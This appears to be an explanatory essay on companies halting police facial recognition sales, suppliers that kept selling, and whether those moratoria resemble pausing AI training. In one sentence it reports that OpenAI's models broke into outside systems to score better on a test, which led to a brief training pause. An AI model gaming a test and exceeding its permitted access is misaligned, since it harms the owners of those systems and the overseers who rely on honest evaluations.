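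This is a stronger safeguard than a contract clause that customers accept at sign-up, because Microsoft asks about the purpose before the first search. It still relies on applicants to describe their plans honestly.

In the same announcement, Microsoft withdrew features that were supposed to infer emotion, gender, age and similar attributes from a face, except for controlled uses such as an app for blind people. The withdrawn features included the kind of gender classifier that *Gender Shades* had tested. Microsoft's reasons included the lack of an agreed definition of emotions and the risk of discrimination. The withdrawal applied to customers generally, not only to police.

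Microsoft's 2026 wording goes further than Smith did in some respects. *What is the Azure Face service?*, as it stood in May, repeats the 2020 pledge and requires every customer who sets up the service to agree not to use it "by or for" a US police department. The word "for" also covers a contractor who builds a search tool for police, or another agency that runs a search on their behalf. Detectives in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' bans by having other agencies run searches for them.

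In its June 2026 guidance on responsible use of the service, Microsoft prohibits use "by or for state or local police in the U.S.", a written rule that leaves out federal agencies. It also bans police anywhere in the world from running real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. This second ban would cover the California agency's request and is not tied to any future law.

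Federal agencies and foreign police can still apply for the uses that Microsoft approves for governments. These include:

- helping to prosecute or defend a suspect whom police have already caught, if the country has a fair and independent judiciary and the person is not a minor;
- responding to an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- identifying missing people, the dead or victims of crime.

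The list does not include searching for an unknown suspect. On paper, the FBI could therefore use the service to confirm the identity of someone in its custody, but not to generate leads unless lives were in danger. Microsoft's terms for federal agencies are stricter than Amazon's. Its terms for local police are also stricter, because Amazon lets them search for missing people and Microsoft's ban has no such exemption.

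### The ban reaches general-purpose models

Azure also sells access to OpenAI's models, including versions of GPT-4 that accept pictures. A developer could try to make such a model identify people, though it is not a face search product. An early version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* prohibited all users, explicitly including state and local police, from identifying people by their faces.

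In May 2024 Microsoft rewrote the terms to single out US police departments and added the worldwide ban on mobile cameras. This was largely a clarification, since the old wording had covered everyone, though Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* presented it as a new limit. The new terms also kept a general rule against identifying people by their faces.

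The rule restricts facial recognition but does not bar police as customers. In April 2024, Axon, which makes police equipment, launched a tool that uses GPT-4 to draft police reports from body camera audio. Microsoft's facial recognition terms do not affect such a product, even though police are its only intended buyers.

In 2025 Microsoft merged its rules for AI services into a single code of conduct. The April 2025 version bans facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". Microsoft can approve some customers for exceptions to the code's general rule against identifying people by face, but the police ban has no exceptions. A 2020 pledge about one product thus became a condition of using some of the most capable general-purpose models of 2025, though it did not slow the development of those models.

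### Microsoft's answers to the five questions

Microsoft ruled out selling facial recognition to US police departments, though by its own account it was not making such sales. It later required every customer to get approval and withdrew its emotion and gender features. Microsoft continued to develop the technology. Its 2022 announcement of the access restrictions also described new data collection to reduce differences in accuracy between groups and a new tool to flag poor images.

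The pledge cost Microsoft no current police revenue, if Smith was right about its customers. Microsoft gave up a share of a future market, which technology companies saw as worth billions of dollars across all uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*. The pledge also carried some political risk. Richard Grenell, a former acting director of national intelligence, called for the government to bar Microsoft from federal contracts over it, and President Trump retweeted him. Microsoft was a large federal supplier, so a ban could have cost it far more than the lost police sales, but it did not back down.

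The protests and its rivals' example explain the timing of Microsoft's decision. Smith said the moment called on the company "to listen more, to learn more", and critics had spent that week asking why Microsoft had not followed IBM and Amazon. Microsoft had refused the California sale and published its principles well before the protests, so they don't explain the underlying policy. The company seems to have had real doubts about the technology's accuracy on women and minorities, and it also wanted a law that would let it sell to police.

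Smith and Nadella predicted that less careful suppliers would fill the gap. Bailey noted that Clearview AI was already dropping its private clients in June 2020 to sell only to law enforcement. Microsoft had no police department customers, so its halt can't have sent any to a rival that month, though the California agency may have gone to another supplier in 2019.

The halt has lasted more than six years, and Microsoft has extended it to more products. Improvements in the software cannot end it, because it depends on legislation. Microsoft never promised a permanent halt, though it has come to look like one because Congress has not passed a law. A weak federal law could end the halt sooner than a strong one that took longer to pass.

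## The suppliers that kept selling, and two other companies that stopped

In June 2020 most police forces that used facial recognition had never bought it from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft, and within weeks several of their suppliers said they would keep selling. The three companies' moratoria therefore left little of the gap that Brad Smith had warned less careful companies would fill.

### Who was selling to police in 2020

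A police face search often involves two companies. A developer writes the matching algorithm, and an integrator builds it into a system that holds the force's mugshots. The developers included Japan's NEC, France's Idemia, Germany's Cognitec and the American firm Rank One Computing. DataWorks Plus was the integrator behind the system San Francisco's police tested in 2019. It also supplied the Michigan system, running algorithms from NEC and Rank One, that led Detroit detectives to Robert Williams. Clearview AI does both jobs and searches its own database of photographs copied from websites.

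*Tech giants face off with police*, a news summary from June 2020, repeats the Wall Street Journal's customer counts. Clearview had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada, and NEC had 20. Idemia worked with the New York police and the State Department. Three smaller firms, Ayonix, iOmniscient and Herta Security, each had a handful.

The three departing firms had few known police customers by comparison. Microsoft said it had no US police customers, IBM gave no figures, and Amazon's only publicly known police customer after Orlando ended its trial was Washington County. Even if Amazon had 25 more that it never disclosed, they would equal only about 1% of the customers in the Journal's count. This compares customers rather than searches, and some of Clearview's customers may have searched very little. But CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020)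 also quotes Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that the three were "not very significant players in the product market".

Clearview, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient told CNN they would keep selling to police. NEC's American president expressed grief over Floyd's death and said the company would maintain its partnerships with law enforcement. Ayonix's chief executive called police departments "good customers". Cognitec said it had stopped offering a product that let officers identify suspects in the field, though its website still listed one.

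Ingelbrecht explained that for these firms facial recognition was "their bread and butter", so they had far more to lose than Amazon or Microsoft. The companies that stopped were therefore the ones that had the least to lose by stopping.

The situation in Europe looked similar. At least ten European police forces already used facial recognition, according to the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, but its researcher Nicolas Kayser-Bril told The Jakarta Post (2020) that he had never seen a contract between any of the three companies and a police force.

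### Clearview AI's growth

Clearview became the best-known supplier after the New York Times exposed it in January 2020. Its founder, Hoan Ton-That, said then that it worked with 600 law enforcement agencies. Logs leaked to BuzzFeed News soon afterwards listed about 2,900 institutions, from college security departments to attorneys general's offices, in countries including Australia and Saudi Arabia.

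In April 2021 BuzzFeed News reported that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 US agencies had run Clearview searches. According to IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021), agency leaders often did not know about the searches, and some employees had searched for protesters or for their own friends and relatives. Some of Clearview's early use came from individual officers trying the app without their departments deciding to buy it. One company's refusal to sell has no effect on this kind of adoption when another gives officers logins.

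Most later figures come from Clearview, as reported in Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*, the BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police* and The Record's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year*.

| Date | Police use | Images in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 600 agencies | 3 billion |
| March 2022 | 3,100 US law enforcement clients | more than 20 billion |
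| March 2023 | Nearly 1 million searches for US police to date | 30 billion |
| Mid-2024 | 2 million searches in the past year, double the year before | 50 billion |
| February 2026 | No figure | more than 60 billion |

Police had not confirmed the 2023 search figure, and the numbers don't fit together well. If searches doubled to 2 million in the year to mid-2024, about 1 million took place in the year before, which would leave almost none of the 2023 total for Clearview's first several years. The figures are still clear enough to show that police searches rose steeply after the three large companies stepped back.

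Some of the new users started in the same weeks as the protests. Pipitone reports in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* that the police at Nashville's airport have used Clearview since May 2020.

This business brought in surprisingly little money. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs* reports that in early 2025 Clearview had annual recurring revenue of $16 million and was not yet profitable. Amazon's revenue in 2020 was about 24,000 times as large, so taking all of Clearview's customers would have added almost nothing to it.

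### What the courts took away from Clearview

The main legal limit on Clearview in the United States comes from Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their face data, and lets those people sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. The ACLU sued Clearview under the act, and in a May 2022 settlement the company agreed to a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the act. It also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out and, for five years, not to sell to anyone in the state, including the police.

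The settlement closed the private market to Clearview but still let it sell to police elsewhere. Hamilton (2026) notes in *In re Clearview AI*, an opinion for a federal appeals court, that by that date at the latest Clearview's only customers were government agencies and their contractors. In effect, the law pushed the company towards the customers that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had just turned away.

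Hamilton's opinion concerns a separate class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face is in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the parties agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at its January 2024 valuation. Objectors complained that this tied people's compensation to the growth of the business they were suing. The court threw out the deal on 13 July 2026 because people outside four favoured states, who would have received one share for every ten that went to an Illinois resident, had no separate representation. It did not reject the deal because of the objectors' complaint or because the deal let Clearview carry on.

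Two other cases threaten Clearview more directly. A California jury trial is due to begin on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. In Britain the company is fighting a fine from the Information Commissioner's Office. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports its arguments that its software does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Clearview has an interest in exaggerating, but the second claim is plausible because its advantage over NEC or Idemia is its gallery, which a court can order it to delete.

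### Federal agents with phones

Clearview struggled to win federal business until 2025. That September, ICE signed a $9.2 million contract with the company, committing $3.75 million up front. The full contract was worth more than half of Clearview's annual recurring revenue at the start of the year. Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract* says the contract is for investigating child sexual exploitation and assaults on law enforcement officers.

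Customs and Border Protection moved more slowly. In June 2025 it spent $45,000 on Clearview for the Border Patrol's Spokane and Yuma sectors. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $225,000 for 15 one-year licences, or $15,000 each, for its intelligence units and National Targeting Center. The contract provides for a privacy assessment, but Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* found no public sign that the agency had completed one.

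Other buyers include the FBI, the Army and the US Marshals Service. In June 2026 the State Department moved to buy licences for police in Colombia, according to Biometric Update. The Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview months before it announced that it wanted to buy six accounts, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026).

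Immigration agents also carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the camera at someone in the street, and the app compares the face with government records and returns a name, biographical details and any deportation order. The matching software comes from NEC, according to a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inventory covered in Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. NEC promised in 2020 to keep working with law enforcement.

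The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, for example, a search of 1.2 billion faces would return 12,000 wrong candidates. A usable app needs a far stricter threshold or a smaller set of faces to search, and poor street photographs make a strict threshold harder to meet. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* cites a February 2026 WIRED report that ICE had used the app 100,000 times and that the app could not verify who people were.

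The app has misidentified people, and agents have scanned US citizens with it. A Clearview search by DHS investigators also returned the wrong people, according to a court filing in a Minnesota protest investigation that ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* summarised in August 2026.

*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on an internal document, that ICE plans to give a similar app to potentially more than a thousand local police agencies. A lawyer for the ACLU told Cox that the system would keep the data for 15 years. A police force that could not have bought a face search from Amazon, and might never have paid Clearview, would get one from the federal government.

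Oversight has not kept pace. In February 2025, DHS removed its directive on facial recognition from its website, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. The FBI reported 50 uses of AI in 2025, up from 19 the year before. It classed some of them, including facial recognition, as high-impact, but had not finished the required assessments of bias and safety, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

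### The arithmetic of substitution

Suppose a departing firm holds a share s of the market and rivals take over a fraction d of its customers. Total use then falls by

s × (1 − d)

In a hypothetical example, police run 100,000 face searches a month, and the firm that stops selling handles 5% of them, or 5,000. Rivals pick up 90% of those, or 4,500. Only 500 searches disappear, so use falls by 5% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5%.

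Nobody seems to have tracked the former customers of IBM and Amazon from one supplier to the next, so d is a guess. It was probably high for searches of still photographs, because Gartner had counted more than 80 vendors in 2019, several of them said publicly that they wanted the business, and an integrator can swap one algorithm for another. The growth in Clearview's searches is weak evidence of switching, because Clearview would probably have grown whatever Amazon did. But d hardly matters when s is tiny. If the departing firms held 1% of the market and rivals took over none of it, use would have fallen by only 1%.

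The formula leaves out several things, and they don't all point the same way.

A firm's withdrawal has more effect when its customers take time to switch, and a police force needs time to choose a new supplier and sign a contract. If the 90% in the illustration take three months to switch, the loss over the first year is 5% × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 1.6%, three times the formula's answer of 0.5%. After that, the loss settles at 0.5%.

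Price also matters because small forces that would have tried a cheap tool may not buy an expensive one. Amazon charged Washington County $6 a month, while the border agency pays Clearview $15,000 a year for each licence, though the products differ because Amazon's customer supplied its own gallery. The formula counts only existing customers, so it leaves out forces that never sign up.

Stigma may be the largest omission. When three famous companies say that a product is too dangerous to sell to police without new rules, they give city councils and legislators an argument for restricting it. Boston, Portland and several other cities passed bans that year. The protests explain much of that, and the companies' contribution can't be separated out, but a ban binds every supplier, which a voluntary moratorium can't do whatever the value of s.

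However, a replacement can be worse than the system it replaces. A search of Washington County's 305,000 booking photographs covered people the police had already arrested, while a Clearview search covers anyone with a photograph online, yet the formula counts each as one search. Switching from Amazon to NEC could improve accuracy, since NEC's algorithm was among the best in NIST's tests and Amazon had not submitted its own.

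### Axon and the body camera

A halt should achieve more when the company that stops dominates its market. Axon, which makes Tasers, also supplies body cameras to most of the largest US police departments. In June 2019 it said it would not put face matching on the cameras.

Axon had set up an outside ethics board the year before, with members from law, policing, computer science and civil rights. The board's first report concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and would at least have to become far more accurate and work equally well across races and genders. Axon accepted the advice. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company would not commercialise face matching on its cameras for the time being but would keep studying it. Axon also kept its software that finds faces in a video without identifying them, which police use to blur bystanders.

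Axon gave up a product it had not launched, so it lost no existing revenue. Its decision was stronger than Amazon's because customers were less likely to switch to rivals. A smaller competitor, Wolfcom, was soon developing live face recognition for body cameras, but a department that had bought thousands of Axon cameras was unlikely to replace them all for one feature. With illustrative values of s = 70% and d = 20%, the formula gives a 56% fall in the use that would otherwise have occurred.

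Improved software could seem to meet the condition for ending Axon's halt. The board that set the condition broke up in 2022, when nine of its members resigned after Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser.

In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that matched faces against a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Most were listed because police had flagged them as violent, armed or otherwise dangerous, and 724 had serious warrants outstanding. About 50 officers took part in the trial, which ran only in daylight. They received no alerts on the street, and reviewers checked the matches later at the station. Axon did not develop the matching algorithm and would not name the company that did.

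Rick Smith described the trial as early field research, not a product launch, and said that what Axon learned could inform later tests in the United States. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle affect all facial recognition systems and can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. By that account, the technology had not yet met the board's 2019 standard. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or evidence of a benefit.

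Axon's ban on field use therefore lasted about six and a half years, and the company still had no face matching product on general sale when the Edmonton trial began. The ban mattered because Axon, the dominant supplier of police cameras, went without the feature while the software was improving quickly. But Axon alone decided when to move its research from the laboratory to the field, and it chose to do so in another country.

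### Meta and a billion deleted templates

Meta went further than any of the police suppliers in one respect, by deleting data. On 2 November 2021 the company, just renamed from Facebook, said it would shut down the system that recognised people in photographs on the social network and delete the face templates, or stored vectors representing faces, of more than a billion users. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had turned the feature on.

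Meta cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. It also had a financial reason. A court had approved a $650 million settlement that year over Facebook's face data, under the same Illinois law that the ACLU used against Clearview. Automatic photo tagging brought in no direct revenue, and each stored face template could lead to a legal claim. Texas still sued over past use after the shutdown, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024.

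Deleting the templates made Meta's halt harder to reverse than an edit to Amazon's terms of service. Meta could still reverse it, because it kept users' photographs and the DeepFace algorithm that had produced the templates. It also did not rule out using the technology in future products.

Meta began to bring facial recognition back in 2024. It tested face matching to catch scam ads that misuse celebrities' pictures, comparing the face in a suspicious ad with the celebrity's profile photos. It also let people who had lost access to an account prove their identity with a video selfie. Meta said it deleted the face data after each comparison. These uses are much closer to one-to-one matching than the old tagging system was, and Meta's 2021 announcement had allowed for them by naming account recovery as a use worth keeping.

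In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning a feature for its smart glasses, known internally as Name Tag, that would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. Meta might release it that year, and an internal document discussed launching while the civil society groups most likely to object were busy with other concerns. Meta said it was still considering its options. Two Harvard students had already shown in 2024 that they could identify strangers by combining Meta's glasses with a public face search engine, so dropping the feature would not by itself stop people from using the glasses this way.

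If the plan goes ahead, Meta will have replaced the product it shut down with a more intrusive one. Facebook's system suggested names for people in photos users had uploaded, whereas the glasses would do this for people walking past.

### What makes an organisation give up an algorithm

In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, in fields from welfare to policing. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, and the other 16 were still in use. The team counted an algorithm as abandoned if its owners, or a government with power over them, stopped developing, deploying or using it because of actual or possible harm.

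Campaigns tended to pass through six phases, often out of order: people discover the system or its harms, investigate, publicise what they find, argue with the owner, get a decision, and deal with what remains after the system is gone. Amazon's case fits this well. The ACLU's records requests revealed the sales, its $12.33 test and the audits supplied the evidence, and Amazon publicly disputed both before it acted. According to the study, many organisations cited the *Gender Shades* audit when they later halted sales or use of facial recognition.

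Seven factors separated quick abandonments from slow ones: whether the owner had announced the system, whether outsiders could test it, how visible the criticism was and whether the press covered it, whom the system affected, what the owner wanted from it, how many other processes depended on it, and how ready lawmakers were to act.

Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. This helps explain why Clearview has lasted so long, since the people in its gallery are not its customers and cannot cancel. Facebook's tagging fits this pattern less well, because it was a consumer product and lasted about a decade, until the lawsuits became expensive.

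Stand-alone tools were also much easier to drop than tools that other work relied on. Axon had no customers using face matching, and Washington County could go back to searching its mugshots by other means. A police force that has run thousands of investigations through DataWorks or Clearview would have to change more of its work to stop using them.

The study includes only cases with enough public documentation, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. The team suspects that shareholder pressure and financial forecasts influenced some decisions without appearing in the public sources it used. It also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer dropped it. PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen, met that definition although dozens of US cities had contracts for it. After Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company renamed itself Geolitica, and another police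 supplier later bought some of its technology.

Most of the abandonments were the owner's choice. When courts forced one, it usually took years. New laws worked faster, but every relevant law that Johnson and colleagues found banned the use of a technology rather than its development.

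## The 2023 call to pause training

Within days of the June 2020 announcements, Jack Clark discussed what they implied for a favourite theme, "Can we control technology?", in issue 201 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2020). Clark's usual answer was that some people can, "but what about them?" Clark was then policy director at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Both companies faced calls to pause in 2023.

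Clark wondered which companies would fill the void and "arbitrage their reputation for profits". Arbitrage means profiting from a difference in price, and here the difference is in how much bad publicity hurts a company. It hurts Amazon more than a firm few people have heard of, so the lesser-known firm can profit from sales that Amazon turns down. Clearview AI and several others soon said they would make such sales.

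Clark also described a halt that came closer to a training pause. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a widely used program for finding objects in images, had stopped working on it because he worried about how people were using computer vision. His decision did not stop others from continuing the work. Another developer published an improved version within months, and a further successor followed. Clark did not connect either story with a pause in AI development. Another item in the issue contained advice for training large language models, with no suggestion that anyone should hold back.

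### The precedents that writers on restraint chose

Over the next three years, writers who argued for slowing AI looked for precedents in the history of technology, but facial recognition does not seem to have been one of them.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that abandoned projects leave few traces, so people underestimate how often governments and inventors have held back. Maas's examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Maas was keeping a longlist of about 160 candidate cases. The essay does not discuss facial recognition.

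Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering and vaccine trials. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, also keeps a catalogue of such cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Neither list includes facial recognition.

The omission is probably sound, because AI Impacts was looking for cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. The smallest annual value among the cases it has investigated is about $1 billion, for nuclear power in some countries. Amazon's only known paying police customer would have spent about $640 on Rekognition in more than three years. The companies also did pursue facial recognition, since they built it and put it on sale.

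### What the letter asked for

The best-known call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly.

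Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter now has more than 31,000 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the pause would affect very few developers and would leave products already on the market alone. It suggests setting the threshold by the amount of computation in a training run, as a rough measure of how powerful the resulting system would be. In their 2020 moratoria, Amazon and Microsoft did nearly the opposite, restricting customers while continuing development.

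The institute cited its own precedents. A footnote to the letter names human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. The answers cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), from the institute's newsletter, cites the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to influence how the United States used the atomic bomb. The institute published a policy paper in April. *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists seven recommendations from it, none of which mentions facial recognition.

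Asilomar is the better precedent for what the institute wanted, because the scientists involved stopped the research itself and wrote the conditions for restarting it. But they did not depend on selling recombinant DNA, so Asilomar offers little evidence about how companies would act.

The July column *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), in the magazine Prospect, seems to come closest to connecting the two debates. It discusses the letter alongside the bans on police facial recognition in more than 20 US cities and states, and argues that refusing to build or use a harmful system can be better than trying to improve it. It does not mention IBM, Amazon or Microsoft, and it presents the bans as a better use of public attention than the pause. A later report on AI "red lines" by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) also discusses campaigns for facial recognition bans and moratoria, as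 part of a wider movement to rule out some uses of AI. The idea that the corporate moratoria are a precedent for pausing training is therefore mostly a later interpretation, and the leaders of the 2023 campaign did not rely on it.

### How people received it, and what the labs did

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, which he thought would set "a terrible precedent". Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-funded think tank, said a pause would give China an advantage. Another critic, quoted in Fortune (2023), thought it impractical to tell a whole industry to stop making money. The 2020 moratoria would have been an obvious but weak reply to that last objection, because the companies had been making little money from facial recognition.

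Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the letter fed the hype about AI while claiming to warn of its dangers, according to Fortune. The letter's first citation is a paper on the risks of large language models that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others. Gebru also co-wrote *Gender Shades*, the audit that Clark credited with starting the chain of events behind the 2020 moratoria. Both episodes therefore drew on Gebru's research, but Bender objected to how the institute used their paper.

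The most detailed objections appeared in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, which considered a moratorium imposed by the US government. It argued that no agency clearly had the power to order one. Officials would struggle to detect violations because data and computing power have many legitimate uses, and they would have to define which systems were too large. As the six months ran out, people would disagree about whether to extend, lift or replace the moratorium.

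Amazon ran into that last problem when its one-year moratorium was due to end in 2021. The objection about detection seems weaker for the largest training runs, which need very large data centres that are harder to hide than a few servers. None of these objections rules out a voluntary pause, and the Brookings commentary accepts that each company may set its own pace.

No lab paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing the company's plans, and it kept working on GPT-4. In the week that the letter became news, Fortune reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all shrunk their AI ethics and safety teams. Amazon and Microsoft were still keeping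 their facial recognition promises at the time.

### The ability OpenAI held back

One frontier model, GPT-4, did come under a restriction on face identification that year. GPT-4 could interpret pictures as well as text, and could recognise some faces. OpenAI first offered its image interpretation through Be My Eyes, an app that describes the world to blind people. OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal told the New York Times in July 2023 that the model mainly identified public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, and was far less thorough than a dedicated tool like Clearview's.

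By then, OpenAI had stopped the app from describing people's faces. Releasing the feature could have broken laws in places such as Illinois and Europe that require consent to use biometric data, and OpenAI also worried about what the model would say about someone's gender or emotional state.

The company published its evidence in a system card, or safety report, in September 2023, when it opened the picture feature to paying users. It had tested whether the model could identify people in photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and, to represent private individuals, its own employees. It then trained the model to refuse such requests. In the company's tests, the model refused more than 98% of them and correctly identified nobody.

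The restriction disadvantaged the people with the strongest case for the feature. Blind testers wanted to know what the people around them looked like, which sighted people can see at a glance. OpenAI acknowledged this and weighed it against privacy and the risk of bias. It did not settle whether a model should identify a historical figure such as Alan Turing, or whether blind users should have different rules.

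OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also forbid customers from building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and from remotely identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, bars US police from using them for facial recognition.

OpenAI's reasons resemble those that critics gave in 2020, and the company was working closely with Microsoft, which had already restricted its own face products, so some influence from the 2020 moratoria is plausible. But the law in Illinois, which had already cost Meta $650 million before Meta deleted its face templates in 2021, could have led to the same decision without the 2020 example. The halt was also limited, since OpenAI withheld only one ability of a finished model, by training it to refuse, and sold the rest. The decision can serve as a precedent for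 holding back a release, but it is not evidence that a lab would delay training its next model.

### The case for the analogy

The most interesting evidence from 2020 is how quickly the companies followed one another. IBM made its announcement on a Monday, Amazon on that Wednesday and Microsoft on that Thursday. They signed no agreement, and none of them made its halt conditional on the others. This supports Grace's point that people often imagine coordination as a treaty when much of it works through norms. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, though some people find it more attractive than modern clothes, because it would seem odd.

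The companies also gave up something. Microsoft risked losing federal contracts, and Amazon has kept its restriction for more than six years. Amazon had resisted two years of campaigning before adopting it. Supporters of a pause could reasonably conclude that pressure that seems to achieve nothing for years may still determine what a company does in a crisis.

Whether AI labs would follow one another in the same way depends on what each gains by continuing alone. Grace models this with a game in which two players each choose whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses one unit, but a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Building alone therefore earns 9, and if both build, each loses 1. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, which is the standard picture of an arms race.

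Grace then supposes that building might destroy everything, which costs each player ten units whoever built. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the average results for the player choosing a row are these:

| | The other holds off | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold off | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Now the best choice is to copy the other player. For any chance of disaster p, building alone earns on average

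(1 − p) × 9 + p × (−11) = 9 − 20p

which is worse than holding off together once p is above 45%. If the other player is building anyway, joining in remains the better choice until p reaches 90%. Below 45% the game is an ordinary arms race. Between 45% and 90%, each player will hold off if it expects the other to.

The model helps explain why the three companies followed one another, although its thresholds mean little because Grace made up the payoffs. For a famous company, the reward for still selling to police after IBM stopped was small, and the embarrassment grew with each rival that left. That made copying attractive even though nobody expected a catastrophe. When an AI lab stops training, its rivals stand to gain its customers and its lead, so the reward for carrying on grows. They would copy the halt only if they thought the danger of the next AI model outweighed that reward, or if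 public anger made carrying on as damaging as selling to police had become in June 2020.

### The case against

Two of the three companies stopped selling to a class of customers, and IBM withdrew a product. Only IBM was reported to have ended research, and the evidence for that is thin. A lab that copied them would stop offering its newest model to some customers while it trained a better one, which would not have been a pause under the terms of the 2023 letter.

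Police facial recognition was also a marginal product for IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, whereas frontier models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that investors have already spent heavily on the assumption that development will be fast, so they too will resist a slowdown. The three companies had no comparable group of investors who had bet on police facial recognition.

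By June 2020 the public could see what was wrong with facial recognition. Auditors had published error rates, and the ACLU had matched members of Congress with arrest photographs in a test that cost $12.33. The institute's letter dealt largely with future dangers, such as the loss of control over civilisation, which no one could demonstrate with a cheap test. Maas had already observed that public aversion and a long period of development without a profitable product had helped restraint in some past cases, and that both conditions were weaker for AI.

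This objection has lost some of its force since 2023. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said in July 2026 that OpenAI had been forced to pause training because its own models had broken into outside systems to score better on a test. The letter had not led OpenAI to pause, but this visible harm did, briefly.

Clark's question about rivals is harder to answer. The 2020 moratoria removed few police searches because the firms that halted had a tiny share of the market. Fewer companies can train frontier models than can match faces, so a joint halt by the leading labs would remove far more of the activity. But *Who Can Say No?* argues that a lab that stopped alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. The institute answered in 2023 that a public commitment by all the labs would relieve each of them of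 the pressure to continue, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is a good argument for a joint pause, but it gives no single lab a reason to go first, whereas IBM went first in 2020 and lost little by doing so.

The 2020 cases also cast doubt on the proposed length of six months. The institute admitted that the rules it wanted would take longer than that, but hoped the pause would build political will. Amazon had given Congress a year to act on the same reasoning, and Microsoft was still waiting for a national law more than six years later.

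### Coordinated pausing

In September 2023, six months after the letter, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain proposed a pause with a trigger in place of a date. Under the scheme of Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, labs would halt whenever a test showed that a model had a sufficiently dangerous ability, such as helping someone to develop a biological weapon. It has five steps:

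1. A developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to any it has already released and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
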